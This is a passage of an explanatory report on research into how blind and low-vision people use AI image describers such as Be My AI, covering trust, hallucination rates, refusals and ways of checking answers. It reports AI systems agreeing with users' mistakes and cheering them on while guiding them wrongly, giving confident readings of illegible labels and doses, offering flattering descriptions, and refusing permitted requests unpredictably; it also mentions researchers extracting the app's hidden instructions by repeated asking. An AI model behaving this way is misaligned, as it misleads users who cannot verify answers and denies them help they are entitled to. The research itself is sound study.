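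This readiness to trust should carry over to newer software. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), blind and low-vision people rated a modern describer's answers 3.75 out of 5 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.9 that the Twitter respondents gave to far worse software. The questions and samples differ, but the similar ratings give no sign that trust closely follows accuracy. A blind participant in *Say It My Way* (2026) believed what an app read from packaging because it "would not invent information".

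*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) describes a related way of explaining away errors, a "self-blame bias" in which people often blame their own lighting or camera angle when a low-stakes answer is wrong. The 56-year-old in the Twitter study came close to this when she heard a hesitant caption about pasta and broccoli and asked whether the photograph was fuzzy. If the photo had been her own, she might have retaken it without doubting the software.

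The wordings are harder to reuse because they depend on a confidence score, which the developers of many current models do not expose, as Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) point out in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. A single score would also be of little use for a paragraph in which most claims are true and one number is wrong. Chen, Iyer and Pavel therefore look for disagreement between several descriptions. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) reports that other researchers have made blind people more sceptical by letting them explore an image by touch.

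Blunt warnings may also be unpopular. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites research in which online workers gave their lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance on AI. Facebook's testers had similarly disliked percentages.

Without such warnings, users may judge a description's reliability by its tone. *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025) found that two models describing charts gave no sign of uncertainty by default. When questioned, one model, Claude, listed points as uncertain, all of which it had earlier stated with great certainty. A blind participant in Chen and colleagues' study judged one of the study's least accurate descriptions, of a bar chart, very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be" and "sounded more factual".

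## Be My AI and how its users check what it says

Much of what researchers know about living with fluent descriptions comes from users of Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes app. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first publicly available tool to use a vision-language model specifically to help people with visual impairments. Be My Eyes and OpenAI began building it on GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it until early August, and that by September the test group had grown to 16,000, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. The public release followed on 25 September.

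### How the app works

After the first description, the user can type or dictate questions, send more photos, or press "Call a volunteer" to reach a sighted person through the older part of the app.

The model works under written instructions that users never see. Researchers got the app to reveal them by asking repeatedly and in different ways, and *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reprints the text. The model must copy out any text in an image word for word if the user asks. If it is not sure that an answer is correct, it must suggest the volunteer button. This rule is sensible, but current systems cannot reliably tell what they know from an educated guess, according to research described in Hildebrandt's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (2026). The instructions also give June 2024 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so Be My Eyes must have changed the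 model since the launch. Findings about the app from one year may therefore not hold for the next.

The app's terms of service state that it is "not designed or intended to be used as a mobility aid". Be My AI and its rival Seeing AI also advise people not to photograph personal information, according to Stony Brook University's *Can AI Assistants Protect the Privacy of Blind and Low-Vision Users?* (2025). This advice is hard to follow for people who cannot see what else is in the frame, and even harder when they want to read something personal, such as a bank letter.

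Microsoft's free app *Seeing AI* has been in Apple's App Store since July 2017. It reads text, identifies products and describes photos. Google's Lookout does similar things on Android phones. The JAWS screen reader includes Picture Smart AI, which one user said usually returns a more general description from Claude and a more detailed one from ChatGPT. Aira also has an image describer, and many people send their photos to a general chatbot.

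### Fourteen regular users

Xie and colleagues interviewed 14 people, ten of them blind and four with low vision, and collected 50 Be My AI descriptions from participants and social media. All 14 had used the app for at least two months, so the interviews leave out anyone who tried it and gave up.

People used Be My AI to read mail, tell cans apart, get recipe ideas, put outfits together and look over pictures before posting them. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* that five participants used it to learn the layout of keypads, such as the one on a microwave, which it described row by row. It was weaker at working out what users wanted to know. Six participants found it poor with dials. It could recognise a thermostat on the wall but leave out the temperature setting. One man complained that it "loves to make general descriptions"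 and doesn't know what to focus on.

A woman who wanted to change her thermostat ended up calling a volunteer. He told her it looked like 69, asked what temperature she wanted, and talked her through turning the dial to 71. The volunteer had live video and had asked about her goal, whereas Be My AI had a still photograph and had not been told what she wanted to do. Another participant got further with the app by asking what the arrow was pointing at.

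These interviewees also reported invented details, wrong guesses about people's age or gender, and doubtful interpretations of what an animal was doing. They relied instead on their memory of a place, sounds, their own judgement, or another person.

### The Maryland study

Interviews depend on what people remember, so they miss errors that users never noticed. For *Say It My Way*, a team mostly from the University of Maryland therefore collected users' actual exchanges with Be My AI. Eleven blind people, four of them totally blind, practised with the app in a laboratory, used it in their own lives for ten days and then reviewed some of the results with the researchers. This produced 418 exchanges with versions 6.0 to 6.3 of the app, 55 in the laboratory and 363 during the ten days.

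*AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles* (Mirchandani, October 2026), a press article on the study, highlighted the length of the app's answers. In the median diary exchange, the user entered 10 words and the app replied with 160. More than half of the participants complained that they could not attach a question to the first photo and had to listen to a general description before asking. A woman looking for her TV remote said she could have taken the next photo sooner if the app had just told her the remote wasn't in the picture. Long answers also make errors harder to spot, since a listener who wants one fact has little reason to check the others.

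Participants had learned several ways of steering the app in the laboratory, but they mostly just asked it questions. Some found their own methods. One told the app she was about to photograph her hand touching a bottle, and asked whether to move it left, right, up or down. Another, tired of hearing that things were at the "top left of the image", explained that she was blind and couldn't see what was in the frame. The app then described where the object was relative to the things around it. It is odd that she had to say so, because the instructions extracted from the app state that the model is assisting a blind person.

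Some failures were caused by the photograph, usually when users needed to read text on packaging. One participant tried many angles and distances on a bottle without getting a clear picture. Sending more photos solved 66% of the cases in which the information was missing or unreadable. Other requests were for things the app could not or would not do, such as measuring a sofa for a cover, guessing the depth of snow or giving advice on medication.

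The remaining failures were wrong answers. The app gave the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, and the user "knew it couldn't be that old". It read the price of a dog bed as $699.90, and the user asked whether the label actually said $69.99. Both users caught the error because they already had a rough idea of the answer. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, where they had no such idea and no easy way to check. Xie and colleagues' interviewees had praised descriptions of microwave panels. They may have been right about their own microwaves, but people who can't check a panel would also praise a wrong description until the microwave did something they didn't expect.

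The study's success rates need the same caution. Participants counted 83% of the 302 exchanges with short follow-up questions as successful, meaning they felt they had got what they needed. In the laboratory, one woman told the app its answer was helpful although she had not found the door with it. By contrast, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) reports that 22.2% of a similar app's answers were wrong. The Maryland participants also used the app mostly under easy conditions, as they were in familiar surroundings in 88% of their exchanges and not in a hurry in 85%.

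Their trust varied with the task and was lowest for finding things and moving around. One user would not use the app on the street because it would take her attention off her surroundings, and another preferred human help when traffic cones blocked her way. They trusted the app more to name food, clothing or a car. They disagreed about whether to trust it with printed text, but they checked its readings less often than the locations it gave, and generally accepted a reading that fitted their expectations.

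### Deciding what to check

Checking everything would cancel the time the app saves, so people choose what to check. For *"I look at it as the king of knowledge"*, Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind users of generative AI and found that this choice depended on the context, the stakes, whether the user could verify the answer, and how believable it was. The other studies include examples of all four.

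For *Everyday Uncertainty*, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind screen reader users in the United States between April and September 2024, and 19 of them discussed Be My AI. One man uses AI descriptions to pick photos to share online. It doesn't bother him if the software names the wrong kind of palm tree, because he only needs to know whether the photo shows scenery or people.

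One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, a 2026 study with six interviews, would double-check anything to do with medicine but did not care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. Several of the Maryland participants also took medication labels to a sighted person.

When users can't verify a description, they may trust it even though they should check it. This happened with the microwave panel, where users "defaulted to trust", in the Maryland team's words. Believability is the least dependable of the four because it helps users catch only errors that sound wrong. A user could catch an old date on a fresh salad but miss a date that is two days off.

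Tang and colleagues attribute such choices to a general attitude they call everyday uncertainty. Their interviewees expected errors from AI, sighted helpers and websites, and took what was useful from each. One asks Google's Gemini for sources on a policy question, expects half of the links to be wrong or dead, and uses the answer for its search terms. Several did not use AI for anything important. They were more sceptical than the Twitter users who explained away a skateboarder in 2017. The comparison is not fair, though, because Tang and colleagues asked experienced users how they deal with errors, whereas MacLeod and colleagues watched what people did with errors they had not noticed.

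Users who doubt a description may also wrongly blame their own photo, a self-blame bias found in the six interviews from 2026. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one participant said of badly taken photos. Users have good reason to suspect their photos, since taking another one solved most of the problems with missing or unreadable information in the Maryland diaries. The app also encourages self-blame. When asked how to take a better picture, it gave general tips such as holding the camera steady and lighting the room well, which often didn't address the real problem, a badly framed object. A user who gets this advice after every failure may keep retaking pictures without considering that the model might have misread a good one.

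It would help users to know whether an error came from the photo or the model. Some of the Maryland participants wanted spoken cues like those an iPhone camera gives, such as "tilt left". Students at the university have built a prototype, VerifAI, which can ask for a clearer photo when an answer might otherwise be inaccurate, according to UMIACS, the university's computing institute. If an app reliably warned users about bad photos, they would know that an error without a warning was probably the model's.

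### Ways of checking

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people about how they check the output of such apps and contest mistakes. Participants ran into errors with complicated page layouts, languages and culturally specific objects. They experimented with the apps, used touch, smell and other non-visual skills, compared devices, and brought in sighted people when it suited them.

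Touch, smell and a cane are the quickest checks, and they don't depend on the software. One Maryland participant used her cane to check that the exit door was where the app had described it, and called the cane and the app a "tag team". A man in Tang and colleagues' study was about to microwave what Seeing AI had identified as a hot pie when he checked the package and found macaroni cheese. These checks don't work for print, colour, or packages that feel the same.

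The next easiest check is to take another photo. One of the six people interviewed in 2026 takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the app if it answers "bottle" three times. This works well against blur and bad framing, which change from shot to shot, but badly when the model makes the same mistake in every photo of an object. The blind researcher on Tang and colleagues' team had this problem with a radiator panel. He turned its controls on and off and reworded his questions to see whether Be My AI would detect the change. He learned only by asking his partner that the app had kept adding details that weren't there, such as a green power button when the button had no light. He called this a turning point, after which he could not fully trust the app.

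Challenging an answer takes even less effort than taking a new photo, but it is hard to know whether the second answer is more reliable. A participant in the 2026 interviews liked being able to ask "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and hear that it was, on a closer look, maroon. The Maryland team also saw the app correct itself after such questions, but could not tell whether it had gone back to the image or just agreed with the user. The question about the dog bed contained the answer, whereas "Read me the price again, digit by digit" doesn't suggest one. That request is better made in a new chat, where the earlier wrong answer isn't part of the text the model is continuing.

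Comparing two apps can be a stronger test, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that each app misreads 100 labels out of 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10 labels and both right on about 810, so when they agree they will be wrong at most 1.2% of the time (10 out of 820). But if they give the same wrong reading on 60 labels and are both right on 860, they will be wrong 6.5% of the time when they agree, which is not much better than the 10% for one app alone. Shared mistakes are likely where apps use models from the same supplier. Be My AI and one half of JAWS's Picture Smart AI have both used OpenAI's models.

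A barcode is a better check because looking it up doesn't involve the model that describes the image, so the two are unlikely to fail together. Another of the six scans the barcode first and, if it comes up as beans, listens for whether the AI also describes a can of beans. Barcode lookup only works for packaged goods, and it doesn't give an expiry date.

People in several of the studies asked a sighted person about money and documents. This is the strongest check available to most users, but many of Tang and colleagues' interviewees hesitated to press the volunteer button, partly because the quality of help varies and partly because they would have to start over with a stranger after putting effort into the AI. One woman said that helpers assume she can't do things and describe everything when she has asked for one small detail. Others choose helpers for what they know; for example, one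 woman asks her mother about colours, her father about cars and an artist friend about art.

Sighted people also make mistakes, especially after hearing the software's answer. One interviewee retold a post he had found online about an AI description of a person with their hands on a braille book. The poster had asked an Aira interpreter, who agreed with the description. When the picture was shared with a group, the "book" turned out to look more like a sheet of candy buttons. Asking an interpreter "Is this a braille book?" can influence the answer, much as asking the model "Does it say $69.99?" can. In both cases, it helps to ask what the picture shows before mentioning the app's answer.

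Users have fewer ways to contest an error than to detect one. In the version the Maryland team tested, Be My AI had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons at the end of a chat, and did not carry corrections over to the next chat.

### Live description

Nearly all these checks take time, but in 2026 describers increasingly work on live video. Google's Gemini Live, in which the user talks aloud with the Gemini model, has a feature for blind and low-vision people, Guided Vision, that describes what an Android phone's camera shows (Digital Matters, *Guided Vision in Gemini Live*, 2026). ScribeMe, an app by an Egyptian developer, runs on phones and on Meta's smart glasses and has thousands of users in 140 countries (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world*, 2026). The developer's 16-year-old sister, who went blind five years ago, said she "could truly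 see" when she used it on a safari in Kenya and heard a running commentary on the animals, their distance and what they were doing.

Errors matter more in directions than in a safari commentary. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) had blind and visually impaired people try ChatGPT's live video on everyday tasks. According to a summary by A11y Paradise, the system agreed with users' mistaken statements and encouraged them ("You're almost there! Keep going!") while guiding them wrongly. The summary warns of a "false sense of security". The system also failed to keep track of routes the user had already taken, and when asked about a jar of oregano, it gave the usual ingredients without reading the label.

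The oregano answer is the same kind of error as the ramp that a model adds to a picture of an entrance, but in live use it goes by in a second or two. With a photograph, the user can send the same image to another app or to a friend. Live video does reduce framing problems, and a user can test a direction by taking one step and asking again. The participants treated the system as an addition to their cane and orientation skills, not a substitute. The Maryland team concludes that the faster pace makes short and accurate answers more important.

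### Describing people

The most bitter dispute in Be My AI's short history began during the 2023 test, when OpenAI's system started to blur faces or leave them out of descriptions, and sometimes rejected photos of people altogether. David Redmond, writing on the website of the charity Vision Ireland, recalls arguments in Facebook groups at "boiling point". Some people felt they had lost a game-changing tool, and they blamed Be My Eyes.

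Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), published a week before the public release, called the limits frustrating and said the company shared its users' view. It distinguished describing a face from identifying one, which raises legal problems that would take longer to settle. Without descriptions of faces, it argued, blind people can't easily check their own appearance or enjoy family photos and social media, and they miss part of what everyone else gets from films and the news. It accepted that OpenAI had "legitimate privacy considerations" and that both companies had to follow a patchwork of national and international laws.

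The privacy argument is weaker than it looks for an ordinary snapshot, because sighted people who receive the photo can see the face, so withholding a description protects the subject only from blind recipients. The argument is stronger against a general tool, because a company can't tell whether the person sending the photo is blind, and software that sorts millions of strangers into categories could be used for other purposes. Descriptions can also be wrong. Facebook left gender out of its alt text in 2016 because a photo does not settle it, and the misjudged ages and genders that Xie and colleagues found suggest that error remained a concern even with better models.

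By 2024 the app was describing people, but users could not predict what it would refuse to describe. One woman told Tang and colleagues that the tools seemed to have "backed off on guessing gender even, or ethnicity". Others were refused descriptions of photos showing a shooting, male body parts and bathrooms. In one case Be My AI would not describe a bathroom until the user mentioned the danger of bumps on the floor. A woman who objected to such refusals said, "Everybody else in my world can see it," though she wasn't sure she wanted to see the pictures herself. The instructions extracted in 2025 allow the model to describe adult content, so Be My Eyes seems to have relaxed that restriction.

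An omitted detail is harder to notice than a refusal, because nothing in the description shows that something is missing. One of the Maryland participants, a lawyer, found that the app had left out elements it treated as inappropriate. After that, he began asking about pictures piece by piece.

Many of the questions users ask about people concern their own looks. The lawyer wanted a "hurry" button to use before going out, which would tell him only whether his clothes had a stain. Another participant told the app that she was the woman in the blue and white striped dress holding a white cane, then went through her outfit item by item, down to her earrings, to make sure she looked good in the photo. A third would welcome being told that her clothes matched but a red shirt would look better.

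A friend could quickly confirm the factual part of such an answer, like the stain or the match. The compliments are harder to use. Seven of Tang and colleagues' 20 interviewees complained of "cheesy" descriptions in which every room was beautiful and every sofa cosy. One said the app sometimes called her backyard lush and breathtaking, and she suspected it wasn't all that incredible. If an app calls everything beautiful, the wearer learns nothing from its praise of a dress, and can't check that praise by touch, a barcode or a second photo.

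One woman in that study has found a way round this. She asks sighted friends to pick their three favourite photos from a set and explain why, then uses their reasons to decide what to ask Be My AI. She has learned to ask simple questions, such as whether her finger is in the picture. She is not sure they will keep working, because the models seem to her to change almost daily.

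## A two-week diary of questions put to an AI describer

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* reports a diary study that Ricardo Gonzalez Penuela, Crescentia Jung and colleagues at Cornell University ran from October to December 2024. They compared each of the AI describer's answers with its photo, which is necessary for counting the errors that users miss.

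The diary study had 20 participants, mainly in the United States, recruited through the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, a San Francisco charity. Thirteen were blind and seven had low vision, and all had used Be My AI or Seeing AI before. Each used a describer for whatever they liked for two weeks, then gave an interview.

Commercial apps don't let researchers collect this kind of data, so the team built its own iPhone app, VisionPal, which worked like Seeing AI and Be My AI but ended each use with a short survey. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the descriptions and answers. The team instructed it to describe each photo in one sentence and leave out anything that might be obvious to a blind person. They kept the first description brief so that people would ask for what they needed, which people did in 375 of the 551 diary entries (68%).

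One participant, who makes clay sculptures, started 46 conversations, many of them to learn how his pieces looked to a sighted person. A Paralympic athlete checked from a gym treadmill that her guide dog was still nearby. A man preparing to move house asked the AI to identify his boxes. Eight people photographed their computer screens when their screen readers failed.

### How the researchers marked the answers

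The team defined a hallucination as any information in a description that had no matching evidence in the photo, whether a wrong detail or an invented object. A description with no hallucinations scored 3, one with a single hallucination scored 2, and one with two or more scored 1. In their example, the photo shows an aeroplane's overhead bin labelled for row 13. A description that places the bin at seat 12B has one hallucination, and one that also gets a suitcase's colour wrong has two.

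Omissions cost nothing under this scheme. A description of the village hall's entrance that left out the steps would have scored 3.

The researchers first decided whether each question could be answered from its photo. A photo can show whether a cat is awake, for example, but not what it is feeling. They judged 549 of the 626 questions answerable. They marked a reply as partly correct if it was true but incomplete, and as partly incorrect if it mixed true and false statements. Three researchers marked two people's diaries together and divided up the rest, and one of them then reviewed everything. They do not report how often they agreed.

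### Descriptions and answers

Of the 550 first descriptions that the team scored, 505 (91.8%) contained no hallucination, 41 contained one and four contained more.

The answers to questions were much worse. The app answered 311 of the 549 answerable questions correctly, 35 partly correctly, 43 partly incorrectly and 79 incorrectly. It abstained on 59, ignored four and failed for technical reasons on 18. The most common type of question (156) was about text or graphics, such as labels and signs.

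| Reply | All answerable questions (549) | Text and graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| True, though sometimes incomplete | 346 (63%) | 64 (41%) |
| Wholly or partly false | 122 (22%) | 54 (35%) |
| Abstained | 59 (11%) | 28 (18%) |
| Ignored the question or failed | 22 (4%) | 10 (6%) |
| **False share of the answers given** | **122 of 468 (26%)** | **54 of 118 (46%)** |

The researchers' headline error rate of 22.2% is the 122 false answers divided by all 549 questions, including the 81 that got no answer. Someone who has just heard an answer needs the share of given answers that were false, which is 26% (last row). For text, the two rates are further apart, at 35% of questions and 46% of answers, because the app abstained more often.

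The app did better on other questions, correctly answering 58% of those that asked it to identify something, 68% of those that asked it to confirm something (such as whether there was orange juice) and 77% of those about visual features such as colour. Only 21 questions asked where something was, and about a third of the replies to them were wrong.

With 549 questions, chance alone gives the 22.2% a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. The true margin is wider because three people asked 28% of all the questions. The figure also leaves out the 77 questions that could not be answered from the photo, on which any definite answer would have been a guess. Depending on how many of those got a false answer, the share for all 626 questions could be between 19% and 32%.

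The team suggests that the gap between descriptions and answers comes from training. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and raters may prefer an answer that sounds helpful to an admission of doubt. The study did not test this, and a simpler explanation probably accounts for much of the gap. A model can limit a one-sentence description to whatever is large and clear, but users then ask about what it left out, such as the grams of sugar in a serving. These questions are harder, so even a model with no bias towards pleasing people would do worse on them.

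### Numbers that sound right

One man asked the app whether a piece of cheese had any blue mould on it. The app replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see some. The app gave another man the wrong seat number on a plane, which confused him during boarding. Both men found out about the errors quickly, because a friend or the other passengers could correct them.

Users rarely notice errors in small print quickly. The app gave wrong cooking times, oven temperatures and portion sizes, a wrong address, and wrong medicine doses, such as mixing up 100 mg and 200 mg. Either dose would sound normal to someone who did not know the right one.

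Medicine labels were a problem for older software too. The Cornell team cites a 2021 evaluation in which Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable camera that reads aloud, recognised every word on flat print such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Poor photos add to the problem. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines this for packaged products, but the diary's error rates already exclude photos too blurred to show the answer.

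### Refusing the legible and guessing the illegible

About one entry in six (91 of 551) contained something sensitive, such as medical or financial information, a name and address, or a face. As with Be My AI, users could not predict when the app would refuse such material. It copied out one man's letter in full, including details of his salary, but would not read similar details from another man's mail. One woman could not get it to describe someone's gender or eye colour, while two other participants easily got descriptions of their own appearance. Another participant got round the refusals by accident when he misspelled his request for a description of a man.

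Most of the app's refusals to read text concerned material it treated as sensitive. When text was unreadable, it usually gave a confident answer anyway. In this study, the refusals could therefore have misled users. After several of them, a user might reasonably have assumed that the app declined when it couldn't read something, and so that any reading it gave came from legible print.

Later models have the same weakness. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading vision-language models on 2,079 questions, many of them altered so that the material no longer supported an answer. With ordinary instructions, the models made up answers to nearly all of the unanswerable questions. An extreme instruction to abstain raised their score on those questions from 1% to 41%, which suggests that the models can partly detect when evidence is weak but usually don't act on it. The questions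 came from scientific and technical material, so the percentages don't carry over to kitchen labels.

VisionPal had no instruction to say when it was unsure, whereas the instructions extracted from Be My AI tell the model to suggest asking a volunteer in that case. The diary may therefore make commercial apps look worse than they were. Nobody has measured how much Be My AI's instruction helps.

### Trust and accuracy

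Participants completed the survey for 446 entries. They rated the information 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.76 for trust, where 3 meant "somewhat trustworthy" and 4 meant "trustworthy". (An early report on the diary, *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, gave 3.75 for trust, so the two figures are not independent evidence.)

Only 26 of the 446 trust ratings were below "somewhat trustworthy", although the app gave 122 false answers. Some of those answers came from the same conversation and others from entries without a survey, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The low ratings typically came from people who had checked the answer at once by acting on it or asking someone sighted. One came from a woman who had followed the app's directions to the wrong place on a car stereo. Another came from the man with the mouldy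 cheese, who might well have given a high rating if no one else had been there.

Another participant gradually stopped cross-checking because the app kept being right. But the app is not equally reliable at everything. Each use begins with a description, which is nearly always accurate, so people build trust on the app's easiest task. Someone who then asks for the dose on a packet is extending that trust to the kind of question the app most often got wrong.

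### The same team's earlier diary

Vision-language models are still a large improvement on earlier systems. Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, ran a similar two-week diary study in which 16 people used an app built on an older Microsoft captioner. The app could not read text or take questions. Of its 316 descriptions, only 101 mostly matched what a sighted person would see, and 114 did not match at all.

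Participants rated the older captioner's descriptions 2.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 2.43 out of 4 for trust. VisionPal's trust rating would be about 3.07 on the same four-point scale, though this conversion is rough because the two studies labeled their scales differently. But the lowest trust rating meant much the same in both studies, and people gave it to 32% of the older captioner's descriptions and 3% of VisionPal's entries.

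The accuracy scores, which averaged 1.95 out of 3 for the old captioner and 2.9 for GPT-4o, are harder to compare. In the first study, the researchers rated how well a description matched a sighted person's view, so a vague caption could lose points. In the second, they marked descriptions down only for false information, which accounts for some of the apparent gain in accuracy.

The old captioner was often so wrong that people learned to treat its descriptions as clues. One woman photographed a church pew to find out what was lying on it, and the app described a wood cabinet with "a white device" on it. She worked out that the device was probably paper and that she had found the sermon notes, and she gave the description a good rating. Another woman wanted to go into a chapel alone and assumed it was empty because the description mentioned no people. It was empty, but a captioner that missed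 someone in a dark corner would have given the same description.

People also tested the app on scenes they already knew. They took 38 photos, 12% of the total, for this purpose. When one man photographed his own kitchen sink, the app's description left out the dishes and silverware. Participants said that using the app at home and in their neighbourhoods taught them how far to believe it. This method worked with the old captioner, for which trust ratings rose clearly with accuracy. A newer model would mostly describe the kitchen sink correctly, so the test would show little about how well it reads small print. A label whose text the user already knows would be a better test.

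### Proposals for a better assistant

From the diary and interviews, the Cornell team concludes that captioning is one skill and helping a person with a task is another, which they call the "visual assistant" skill. They list nine behaviours that make it up. An assistant should:

- keep to neutral facts;
- agree with the user on how much detail to give;
- ask about the user's goal and stick to it;
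- help to aim the camera;
- offer a best guess, with a caveat, instead of leaving out what is uncertain;
- adapt to the person's abilities and situation;
- warn about private material in the picture;
- state its confidence;
- refer the user elsewhere when it is out of its depth.

Several of these came directly from participants. One woman called phrases such as "warm setting" manipulative, because she did not want an app telling her how to feel. The privacy proposal would replace most of the refusals. If an address was in the frame, the app would say so and suggest moving the camera, unless the user wanted the address read.

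Most of the behaviours on the list would make an assistant less tiresome but no more accurate. Those aimed at false answers depend on the model detecting when it is likely to be wrong, and GPT-4o's confident readings of illegible text suggest that it often did not. Stating confidence may not change much either, since different wordings barely affected people's trust in the Twitter experiment. The team's example is more promising than the general rule because it gives the user a check that works even if the model's confidence is misplaced. Asked about some fruit, the assistant would say that it was moderately confident the fruit was ripe and advise the user to check its softness and smell.

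The team suggests that model developers could train for these behaviours, that app makers could write them into a model's instructions, and that users could adjust them through settings. The team did not test an assistant built this way. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people, repeats several of the behaviours as design advice, also without testing them.

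### Limits, and models since GPT-4o

All the participants were experienced users, and beginners might ask vaguer questions or catch fewer mistakes. The team had sensibly told participants not to make critical decisions based solely on the app's information, so the diary can't show how often people would take the wrong amount of a medicine because the app gave the wrong dose. Participants knew that researchers would see their photos, which may have kept some of the most private ones out of the study. Part of the study fell in the American holiday season, when some participants were travelling.

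The biggest limit is the age of the model. Nobody appears to have put the diary's questions to a 2026 model, but a similar test could use Ask&Prompt, the photos and conversations that the Maryland researchers published from their study of Be My AI (*Say It My Way*). The closest substitute is *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on 761 videos, 530 of them posted online by visually impaired people. Its tasks include answering questions, guiding someone step by step and warning of hazards without being asked. The models it tested struggled, most of all with the warnings, but the leading models it names, such as Gemini 1.5, are about as old as GPT-4o.

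Tests of newer models use other kinds of pictures. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) measured how often models acknowledged that they could not see part of a scientific figure clearly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 59% to 73% of cases across four measures, and GPT-5.2 in 8% to 77%. Whether an app tells users that a photo is unclear may therefore depend heavily on which model it uses and how the user words the question.

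*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 522 tasks that require intuitive judgements about pictures and videos, and the model scored 53.6%. These tasks are much harder than reading a label, so the score doesn't show how well the model would handle everyday tasks in a kitchen. When the researchers reran the tasks with the same instructions but no pictures or videos, the score fell to 6.6%. One question asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported the answer. Without the picture, the model answered that a flash flood or mudflow had created it, and cited "exposed roots, uprooted trees, broken logs".

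## Identifying packaged products from blind people's photographs

Pears and peaches come in the same kind of can, so a blind person has little except a description to tell them apart. Researchers can check whether such a description is right by reading the label. Garg and colleagues, from the University of California, Irvine, and Northwestern University, surveyed people about identifying products this way and then tested four vision-language models on photographs that blind people had taken. The test measures how much accuracy a model loses when a photo is blurred, badly framed or turned on its side.

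### Asking the software or asking a person

In March 2025 the team surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who used a screen reader and regularly had AI describe images for them. Of these, 72 had at least a bachelor's degree. Three quarters used AI to identify products at least once a week, and half called a sighted person through an app that often.

Whether respondents preferred AI or human help depended on the item. About two thirds said they would mostly or always use only AI to read a food label (69%), identify toiletries (67%) or find out what an unknown item at home was (64%). Only 37% said so for allergen information and about 27% for expiry dates. In shops, about half leaned towards a human helper. One respondent said human helpers "can often infer or already know where to go".

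Thirty-nine of the 86 respondents (45%) would mostly or always rely on AI alone to read a medicine label, although several of the apps warn against this. But just over half preferred a person when safety mattered most. Privacy may explain the difference, because a volunteer who reads out a prescription learns something about the caller's health. When personal privacy was the main concern, 56% preferred AI. When the concern was companies storing their data, 47% preferred a person, and one respondent called the choice a "catch-22".

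More than half said that they rarely, if ever, had a sighted person check what the software told them about a product.

### The errors people noticed

The survey asked how often errors occurred, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Accurate descriptions that lacked something important scored highest, at 3.82, and completely made-up descriptions scored lowest, at 2.66. Respondents noticed omissions because they wanted a particular fact and didn't hear it, such as the colour name of a lipstick or whether a pack of meat held pork chops or neck bones. They had no such clue when a product name was false, so false names are probably more common than the survey suggests.

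Some mistakes were too absurd to do much harm, such as when an app identified a pregnancy test as a pen and green beans as spark plugs. The worse mistakes confused similar products. Apps described frozen shrimp as frozen chicken and garlic powder as turmeric. One person used the wrong variety of lotion and learned that it had left a white cast on their skin only when someone else mentioned it.

Another respondent's app described canned pears as canned peaches, in a home where the husband is very allergic to peaches. That mistake would only have kept him from eating the pears, but the reverse mistake would have exposed him to peaches. The respondent had no reason to think the app made the mistake in only one direction.

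People took longer to notice errors in identifying medicines. One respondent said an app gave names completely different from those on the packet. Another became suspicious because a prescription was taking too long to finish, and phoned the pharmacy. Experiences like these made people more cautious about using AI where a mistake could be life-threatening.

### Photographs from VizWiz

The team wanted test pictures taken the way blind people take them, so it used photos from VizWiz, a phone app whose blind users sent a photo, usually with a spoken question, to remote helpers who answered it. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) turned those photos and questions into the first public dataset of its kind from blind people. Many of the photos are dark, out of focus or badly aimed. In a later version of the dataset, 27% of the training questions are unanswerable, according to *Vision And Text Transformer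 For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026).

Garg and colleagues started with 23,431 photos and kept those that contained text and that most crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) could caption. From these they picked out pictures of a single packaged product and recorded its type, brand and variety, such as "kidney beans", "Great Value" and "light red". They dropped any photo whose contents they could not agree on. The work on the flawed photos took four researchers more than three months. The final set had 1,859 photos, 729 clear and 1,130 with at least one obvious flaw.

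A sighted person could identify the product in every one of these photos, sometimes after searching online for the packaging. The test is therefore fair, but it overstates how well the models would do in everyday use, which includes photos that nobody could read. The photos also date from 2018 or earlier, and phone cameras have improved since.

### Why caption scores miss the wrong fruit

Developers usually grade captions automatically by comparing them with human-written reference captions for the same picture. A reference caption might be "a can of sliced pears in juice on a counter".

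| Caption | Its words found in the reference | Its word pairs found in the reference | Right fruit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a can of sliced peaches in juice on a counter | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 | No |
| tinned pears | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | Yes |

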